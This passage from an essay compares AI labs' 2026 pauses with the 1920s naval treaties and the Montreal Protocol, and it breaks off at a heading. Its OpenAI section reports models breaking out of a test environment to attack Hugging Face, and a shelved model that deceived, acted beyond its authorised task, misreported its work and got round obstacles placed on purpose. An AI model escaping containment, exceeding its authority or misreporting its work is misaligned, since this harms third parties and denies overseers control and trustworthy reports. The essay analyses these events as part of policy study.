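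### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, came closer to an unconditional promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Williams and colleagues found only a narrow exception, for an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate, if a competitor had passed or would soon pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

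On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update so far. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the situations in which it does promise to delay.

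| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until the model is safe or the lead is no longer significant |
| All close rivals can show strong safeguards | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards and press for regulation | No promise to delay |
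| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No promise to delay |

The change is smaller than some headlines suggested, because the earlier policy already had an exception for careless rivals. But the default has reversed, since Anthropic used to need a reason to continue without its safeguards and now has to stop only if it has clear evidence about its competitors' safeguards. Such evidence will be rare. If five close rivals each have an independent 80% chance of being able to show strong safeguards, the chance that all five can is only 33%.

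Anthropic's promises to delay also cover only what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model does not cross this threshold if it merely keeps progress from slowing.

Anthropic's main reason is what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the careless developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company could not provide some safeguards, such as protection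 from the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible".

These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had not yet had to choose between its promise and its position. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had met its stricter safeguards of May 2025 alone and at reasonable cost. It changed course because it expected to lose, much like rulers who modernised before anyone invaded. Several developers consider themselves more responsible than the rest, and each of them could make the same argument.

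A conditional promise does have one advantage. Rivals gain from an unconditional pause without doing anything in return, but under the new policy, a rival that wants Anthropic to slow down has to show that its own models are safe. This might work among a few companies that could check on one another.

Critics care more about the broken expectation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to his mast. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too. By July, it had written in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly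 consider pausing". This wording leaves the decision to the company's managers when they are under the most pressure to continue.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that, at about the same time, early evidence suggested the company's next model, Astra, might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

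By 10 August, OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to selected organisations. The company therefore did pause as the framework required, but only for about a month, and it was rewriting the framework in the meantime.

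The new safeguards may have set OpenAI back more than the pause did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a 20% overhead sets a company back by about two months. But the setback does not grow over time, and a company with enough money can make up for it by buying more chips.

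OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially in work without human assistance. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said the model showed high levels of deception and did not check back for further directions.

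OpenAI could not simply remove the fault. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new model was more persistent in finishing its tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for an AI system that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but such a system is also more likely to go round one that someone put there on purpose.

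Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improvement than they would have for GPT-6.1, depending on when in October it would have come out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its general index in November, so OpenAI had not fallen far behind its competitors.

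OpenAI either corrected the faults within seven weeks or accepted more of them than it had in September. Outsiders would need results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same two evaluations to tell which. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the new model, has a section on deception. But the company publishes these reports for models it deploys, so any comparison with GPT-6.1 depends on what else it chooses to disclose.

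### Can a company afford to wait?

The hopeful reading is that a rich company can lose first place, survive and come back, as Google and Anthropic did. A more pessimistic reading is that companies hold back only while they have little to lose by it. The lengths of the four delays seem to support the pessimistic reading.

| Model held back | Length of delay | Could customers get something comparable elsewhere? | What ended the delay |
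|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | 22 months | Only from November 2022 | ChatGPT's success |
| Anthropic's first Claude | About a year | Only from November 2022 | Claude's shrinking lead |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a month | Yes | New safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days | Yes | A replacement model |

Companies waited a year or more when no competitor was selling a comparable product, and weeks when one was. But the 2026 delays may have been short because OpenAI had dealt with the problem, in which case they give little idea of how long it would have waited for a problem it could not solve. A month also matters more than it did in 2022. GPT-6.1 would have come out 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra if it had been released as planned, whereas GPT-6.2 came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

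OpenAI probably lost little by its second delay. The company had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month, so it already had something new to sell. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is turning customers away loses little by postponing a product that would attract more. Politics also made the delay easier, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.

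In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI was arguing for common rules, so it had a reason to stress the harm. But when GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research also judged, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals.

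The number of customers who left would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not published it. Its figure of 1.2 billion weekly users dates from the day after it shelved GPT-6.1, too early to show any effect. Seven weeks may also be too short for a loss to show. If a company lost 1% of its remaining customers each week that a rival had the better model, it would lose about 7% in seven weeks, 23% in half a year and 41% in a year. Many companies could absorb the seven-week loss, but a year's loss might frighten the investors who pay for the next model.

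It also matters whether rivals slowed down at the same time. Siegler noted that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both held models back or were still doing so, and that the White House was planning to vet new ones. OpenAI's first delay was therefore not entirely unilateral, even without an agreement. Its second was closer to a test of holding back alone, since Meta and Anthropic both released new flagship models while OpenAI had none to replace GPT-6.1.

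A harder test would be a model that kept failing its safety evaluations for six months while competitors sold better ones. If the hopeful reading is right, the company would report lower sales and keep waiting. But if companies hold back only when they lose few sales by it, the company would find a reason to release the model, perhaps under its clause about rivals. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of that clause, so outsiders should know if it does.

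## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936: rivals who agreed to build more slowly

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI held back without any promise that their rivals would do the same. In the 1920s the United States, Britain and Japan promised each other to hold back on building capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more thinly armoured battle cruisers. They built almost none for about fifteen years, although the American and Japanese navies were planning for war with each other. Capital ships were the most powerful weapons of their day, so Dafoe's theory that military competition forces technology on states should apply to them more strongly than to vaccines or cloning. Britain and Germany had failed to agree on a similar proposal ten years earlier.

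### Churchill's naval holiday

In March 1912, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany. Britain had recently launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17, while Germany's naval budget had almost doubled (Maurer, 2014). Churchill told Parliament that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme, but that if Germany cancelled the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would cancel its own five. In 1913 he twice offered to drop four British ships if Germany dropped two. In October he estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

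Germany turned down every offer. Kaiser Wilhelm II answered that a holiday was possible only between allies. Churchill argued that if both countries stopped, Germany's relative position would be no worse, but Germany was building its fleet to improve that position. Its leaders wanted a political understanding with Britain before they would discuss ships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, also feared that a popular offer from London would help his opponents at home, including treasury officials and the Social Democrats, by then the largest party in parliament.

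The Germans had some reason to be suspicious. Churchill needed his own party's votes for naval spending, and a German refusal would help him get them. His offer also had gaps. The Spectator (1913) reported that the four British ships did not include any connected with a Canadian programme or any that Britain might need in the Mediterranean. In May 1914 Churchill hoped to go to Germany and propose, among other things, that each side inspect the other's navy. The British foreign secretary stopped the visit, and the two countries were at war by August.

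### The Washington treaty

After the war Britain tried slowing down alone. It cancelled three large battle cruisers, hoping that the United States would cut back the huge programme it had begun in 1916 (Goldstein and Maurer, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994). The Americans kept building, and by early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to compete.

President Warren Harding then invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he planned to talk sweetly to them first and, if they refused, to say "God damn you, it's a race!" On 12 November 1921 his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by listing the ships that each country should give up. He told the delegates that the United States had already spent over $330 million on 15 new capital ships and was willing to scrap them all (Harding and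 Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). Under his proposal, the three largest navies would give up a total of 1,878,043 tons, leaving the United States with 18 capital ships, Britain with 22 and Japan with 10 (Associated Press, *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates*, 1921).

In February 1922, five countries signed the treaty, which set limits on total tonnage (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

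| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the signatories could not start new capital ships until November 1931. After that they could replace ships once they were twenty years old, but no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Some exceptions came from bargaining over the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list that Japan wanted to keep. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that in return for Japan keeping it, the Americans finished two of their battleships and the British got permission to build two new ones. France and Italy, whose fleets had fallen behind during the war, could start replacements in 1927.

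The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to strengthen their bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The promise covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii or Singapore.

### Why the three largest navies could agree

After the First World War, Germany had lost its fleet and Russia was in civil war, so three governments controlled most of the world's naval strength and few others could upset an agreement between them. Their ships were also easy to count, because a battleship took about three years to build, much of it on an open slipway in a port full of foreign merchants and diplomats. The treaty therefore had no inspectors. Instead, each government told the others when it laid a keel and how large the ship would be. AI training is harder to observe because a company can do it inside an ordinary-looking building.

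Japan, Britain and the United States were all short of money. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, and its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, privately admitted that the country could not complete the fleet he had planned. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to balance its budget.

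Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official, concludes that the conference mostly ratified cuts that governments had already decided on. Maurer had already argued against this view in the volume he edited with Goldstein, pointing out that most participants expected to keep building. The British thought the Americans would finish their 1916 programme, and were resigned to building eight to twelve new capital ships. The Japanese navy had prepared for several outcomes, from a complete freeze to its full programme. Britain had also tried and failed twice in 1919 to reach a naval agreement with the United States. All three governments wanted some relief because their budgets were tight, but they would probably have settled for a slower build-up if Hughes had not asked for a stop.

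The 5:5:3 ratio was the hardest point to settle. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43% stronger if Japan had 70% of its tonnage, but 67% stronger if Japan had 60%, so Japan's admirals insisted on 70%. Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60% in exchange for the limits on bases. An American fleet would then have to fight nearly 5,000 nautical miles from Hawaii without a large, well-defended base nearby, which partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet.

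American officials knew that he would give way because Herbert Yardley's small secret codebreaking bureau in New York was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* dates the most important one to 28 November 1921. It told the Japanese delegation to avoid a clash with the United States and, if pressed, to accept 5:5:3. Yardley's staff decoded it on 2 December, Hughes held firm, and the Japanese agreed about a week later. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months around the conference.

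The codebreaking affected the treaty's terms more than the likelihood of a treaty. At 70%, Japan's limit would have been 367,500 tons instead of 315,000, a difference of one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Japan's naval leaders had already told Kato Tomosaburo that they considered agreement essential, because Japan could not win a building race.

### What the ratios achieved

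In 1912 Germany refused Britain's offer to cancel five ships if Germany cancelled three, the same ratio Japan accepted ten years later. The ratio alone therefore can't explain why one offer failed and the other succeeded. Japan received the promise about bases, while Churchill offered Germany only fewer ships on both sides. Japan's leaders also expected to fall further behind if the race continued.

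The figures in Hughes's proposal and the treaty support that expectation. Suppose each country had kept the ships on its treaty list and also finished the new ones that Hughes asked it to scrap.

| | Ships on the treaty list (tons) | Other new ships on Hughes's list (tons) | Total as a share of the American fleet | Share under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 618,000 | 100% | 100% |
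| Britain | 580,450 | 171,500 | 67% | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 255,300 | 50% | 60% |

Britain and Japan would probably have started more ships to narrow these gaps, and Japan had eight more planned. But they would have had to pay for them, and the United States could have built more too. The treaty gave both countries a better position than they could count on from racing. The United States gave up a likely lead, but it gained equality with Britain, long the strongest naval power, and avoided the cost of ships that Congress might not have paid to finish.

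An equal limit would not have worked as well. Suppose one country can build ten ships a year and its rival six. If both agree to build four, the stronger country gives up six ships a year while the weaker gives up two, and it loses its whole advantage. If they agree on five and three, each halves its programme and the ratio between them stays the same, so the stronger country has much less reason to refuse. A freeze on all building would also keep the balance for a while, but it would not settle how to replace ships that wore out. The Washington ratios applied to replacements too, so the parties could in principle resume building without starting another race.

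But ratios also rank countries in public. When Japan accepted 60%, Kato Kanji, an admiral unrelated to the navy minister, wept and declared that war with America had begun. Many younger officers came to share his anger and saw the ratio as an insult, regardless of its effect on Japan's security.

### The competition moves to other ships

Hughes had also proposed limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France would not accept the limit on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships that hunt them. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but did not limit how many a country could build. Countries soon built to the maximum as standard. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who thought the conference had ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better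 armed than American ones, to stand in for the battleships it could not have.

The treaty let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, and its limits on total carrier tonnage were about 69% higher than Hughes had proposed. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The two Japanese ships were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

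A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit smaller warships. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer but larger ones. The Depression then made savings more urgent. Under the London treaty of 1930, Japan was allowed just under 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan's share would be about 72% in 1935. The treaty also extended the stop on building capital ships to the end of 1936, in a clause reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy, which could not agree with each other, stayed out of the limits on smaller ships.

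The race in cruisers replaced only part of the race in battleships. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* puts Japan's heavy cruiser limit at 108,400 tons. Britain's limit was 146,800 tons and the American limit was 180,000, for a total of about 435,000. Hughes's list had included nearly 1.08 million tons of new capital ships. The final treaty allowed some of them, but about 910,000 tons never joined the three fleets. The heavy cruiser total was less than half of that, though navies also spent money on submarines, destroyers and carriers.

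Governments also cheated on weight. The treaty measured a ship without its fuel, and each country weighed its own ships. Naval Gazing's history singles out Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers as the worst case. Japan announced them at 8,500 tons, but they displaced more than 10,000. Such cheating produced better individual ships but could not produce a secret fleet, because foreign observers could still count hulls.

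Germany caused a different problem because it had not signed. The peace treaty of 1919 limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. In 1929 Germany laid down the *Deutschland*, a ship of roughly that size with 11-inch guns that outclassed any treaty cruiser. France replied with a fast battleship in 1932, and Italy replied to France with two larger ones in 1934. In 1935 Britain made a separate agreement that let Germany build up to 35% of British tonnage. Germany later announced the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but built it at nearly 42,000.

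### How the system ended

Hamaguchi Osachi, the Japanese prime minister, needed the emperor's help to get the 1930 treaty past the navy. A gunman shot him soon afterwards, and he died the next year. Kato Kanji's allies then pushed the treaty's supporters out of senior naval posts. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations. It also demanded a "common upper limit" that would give it the same tonnage as Britain and the United States, which both countries refused.

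Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, and notice from any one party ended it for all five, so it expired on 31 December 1936. This rule meant the others didn't have to keep to their limits while Japan built beyond its own, but it also let the most dissatisfied member end the whole system. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker agreement in 1936, which limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage. Naval Gazing (2019) describes the agreement's "escalator clauses", which let the parties exceed the limits if a country outside the agreement did. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in 1937.

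The financial reasons for restraint had also weakened. In the 1920s politicians believed cutting arms spending would help their economies. By the mid-1930s government spending, even on warships, seemed to be pulling countries out of the Depression.

### What the treaties saved

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the final Washington treaty led the United States to give up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Much of this tonnage was old ships that would soon have been scrapped anyway, so the 910,000 tons of new ships are a better measure of what the treaty prevented.

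By a rough estimate, the treaty saved the three countries perhaps $500 million in building costs, about a year and a half of American naval spending in the mid-1920s. The *Nelson*, one of the two battleships that Britain built under the treaty, cost about £7.5 million. At that price, 910,000 tons, or 26 ships of the largest permitted size, would have cost about £195 million, or some $900 million. The $500 million is what remains after subtracting what the Americans had already spent on ships they scrapped. The estimate excludes crews, fuel and the further rounds of building that these ships would have provoked.

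Actual budgets fell by more, although this was partly due to postwar demobilisation. American naval spending dropped from about $650 million in the year to mid-1921 to about $330 million two years later. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921 and less than a fifth by the mid-1920s.

No new American battleship entered service between December 1923 and April 1941, and Japan's navy received none between late 1921 and December 1941. The treaties did not prevent a war in the Pacific, and in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Maurer calls the conference "but a truce". But British ministers in 1921 had also feared a naval race with the United States like the one with Germany before 1914, and that race never happened.

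### Did the treaties weaken those who kept them?

Samuel Eliot Morison, an admiral who wrote a well-known history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the United States would have been better prepared if it had never signed the treaties. Costlow argues more cautiously that the treaties encouraged politicians to expect further cuts, so they hesitated to fund even the ships they were allowed to build. Japan then rearmed faster than its rivals. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was an argument for attacking soon.

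Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930 and was secretary of war during the Second World War, blamed Congress and the president instead. He was defending his own treaty, but the building figures support him. At the end of 1933 the United States had less than 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers out of a permitted 135,000. In 1936 it did not plan to reach its full treaty strength until 1942. The treaty expired nearly five years before Pearl Harbor, and the first new American battleship took only three and a half years to build, so the United States had time to build a larger fleet by 1941 if it had wanted one.

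Other historians judge the treaties more favorably. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) reports John Jordan's view that the treaties met their limited aims and served all five countries fairly well. After the war, many Japanese writers thought their country had prospered under the limits and should have kept them. The restrictions may even have helped the Americans fight. Without bases in the western Pacific, their admirals had to develop longer-range ships and submarines and think harder about carriers.

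The critics have a stronger case about shipyards. Admiral Beatty, the head of the British navy, warned in 1921 that a complete stop in construction would cripple the industry. Several yards did close between the wars, and when Britain rearmed in the late 1930s it had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. The Washington treaty would have let the British and Americans start replacing old battleships in 1931, at a slow and regular rate. The London treaty cancelled those replacements to save money, which prolonged the pause in building. A few new ships in the early 1930s would have kept skilled workers employed and given both navies some modern battleships by 1941, without breaking the ratios.

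## Ozone-depleting chemicals and biological weapons: agreements meant to bind every state

The Washington treaty could work with five members because so few countries could build battleships. Far more countries can make a refrigerant or grow anthrax, so an agreement on either has to bind nearly everyone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every state has joined, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which almost every state has joined, bans making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. Factories broke the Montreal Protocol for several years in the 2010s, and scientists caught them by measuring the air. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, and it took a defector to reveal how large its programme was.

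Both treaties have to deal with free riders, parties that benefit from others' restraint but show none themselves. A country that kept its old refrigerants would avoid the cost of replacing them, while other countries' sacrifices protected its people from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) points out that no country could make significant progress on the ozone problem alone, especially in the long run.

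### From 24 countries to all of them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs in stages rather than banning them. Richer members had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries that used little could delay these steps by ten years.

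The Montreal Protocol could not bind any state until at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without fear of cutting back alone. The treaty met this threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

Members tightened the schedule repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010. Members could change the deadlines for chemicals already on the list without a new round of ratifications. According to a United Nations handbook on the treaty, the 1992 deadline changes bound every member. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls this flexibility a keystone of the treaty's success.

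China and India did not join at first. The original rules would have let a developing country use up to 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. At that level the two countries together would have used more than 500,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the world used in 1986. In 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund.

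Substitutes made all of this affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its search for replacements in the early 1980s because it saw no market for them. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there was enough demand, and the treaty then guaranteed that demand. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the new chemicals, so they gained a market to replace the one they lost. Many early replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, though much less, and members later set deadlines for ending their use too.

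An American government estimate from the 1980s suggests how favourable the conditions were. It put the cost of the controls to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at more than $1 trillion, even if no other country took part. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, therefore had good reason to act alone. It still needed other countries to help save the ozone layer, but they did not have to persuade it to act instead of free riding.

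The treaty may also have increased production before reducing it. A country that expects a percentage cut has a reason to produce more beforehand to raise its limit. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence of such behaviour and a net increase in world production. A limit on AI development based on each company's current computing power would give companies the same reason to expand beforehand.

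### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

Promises alone rarely stop free riding. A conference in Toronto in 1988 proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to do so, and none did. Negotiators later added a penalty to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But the country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could demand a generous one or refuse to take part.

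The Montreal Protocol penalizes all non-members in the same way, by barring members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with those countries. Barrett thinks this threat was believable because members would have gained by carrying it out. Without a trade ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to members. He adds that members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough.

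*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses an example with five identical countries. A country that keeps using the harmful product has a private gain of 5. A country that gives it up loses that gain but provides a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. Giving up the product therefore leaves a country 3 worse off, whatever the others do. Yet each country gets 10 if all five give it up and only 5 if none does.

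Trade with each partner is worth another 3. If trade is free for everyone, each country gets 12 from it either way, so all five still prefer to free ride. Suppose instead that treaty members give up the product, and that members and non-members refuse to trade with each other. A country that joins *k* others gets 2(*k* + 1) from the shared benefit and 3*k* from trade. If it stays out, it gets 5 + 2*k*, plus 3(4 − *k*) from trade with the other outsiders.

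| Other countries in the treaty | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

A country does better outside the treaty when two or fewer others have joined, and better inside when three or four have. Beyond this tipping point, each new member makes staying out less attractive. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes: all five countries join and get 22 each, or none join and get 17 each.

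A country that must decide without knowing what the others will do should join only if it thinks each of them is more than 62.5% likely to join. This is why the threshold for entry into force matters. If the treaty binds nobody until three countries have signed, a country loses nothing by signing early. Once the third signs, the remaining two gain by joining.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. When any single player could impose the trade ban on the group, 19 of 20 groups tried it, and four of those failed to get enough players to cooperate. When the ban needed three votes and those who voted for it had to cooperate, 19 groups again tried it and almost all succeeded. In another version, trade was worth only 1 per partner, so a player gained by joining only if all four others did. Fewer than half of the groups succeeded without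 the voting threshold, and three-quarters succeeded with it.

Real countries are not identical, but the dates they joined the Montreal Protocol fit the theory. Wagner (2016) analysed ratification dates in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, and Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the results as showing that early members led others to join because of the trade restrictions. China and India are partial exceptions. Each had a home market large enough to support its own CFC industry, so exclusion threatened them less, and they joined only after they were offered money. A trade ban is probably least effective against countries with large home markets like these, whose membership matters most.

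### The missing CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking them for decades, but less each year. Instruments at remote sites around the world measure the gases in the air, independently of what governments report.

The measured concentration of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25%, from about 54,000 tonnes. Changes in air circulation could explain at most half of the apparent increase.

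Two other observations pointed to a new source. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which suggested a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air that arrived in autumn with industrial pollution from eastern Asia began to carry extra CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues considered whether old foam was leaking faster, but the leakage rate would have had to double within fifteen years, so they concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 in secret.

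In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan that receive air from the Chinese mainland. They combined the measurements with weather data to work out where the plumes had come from, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Most of these extra emissions came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the global increase.

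China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and tightened enforcement. NOAA, the US agency that runs many of the instruments, reports in *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly the level before the violation. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 10,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2017 average. The treaty's members imposed no trade penalty on China, which had its own reasons to act because the factories were breaking Chinese law.

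The extra emissions were less than 4% of the peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Hidden production was larger, later estimated at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, because most of the gas stays in the foam for years. Five years passed between the first extra emissions and their public discovery. Such a delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because it recovers over decades, but an AI company that broke an agreement for five years might be far ahead by the time anyone noticed.

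An instrument that monitors the air in Hawaii cannot distinguish a legal CFC leak from an illegal one, because the treaty still allows companies to make CFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product and feedstock production* suggests that unreported output of this kind has grown. The University of Bristol (2021) reported that members agreed after 2018 to extend measurements to regions with poor coverage.

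### A ban without inspectors

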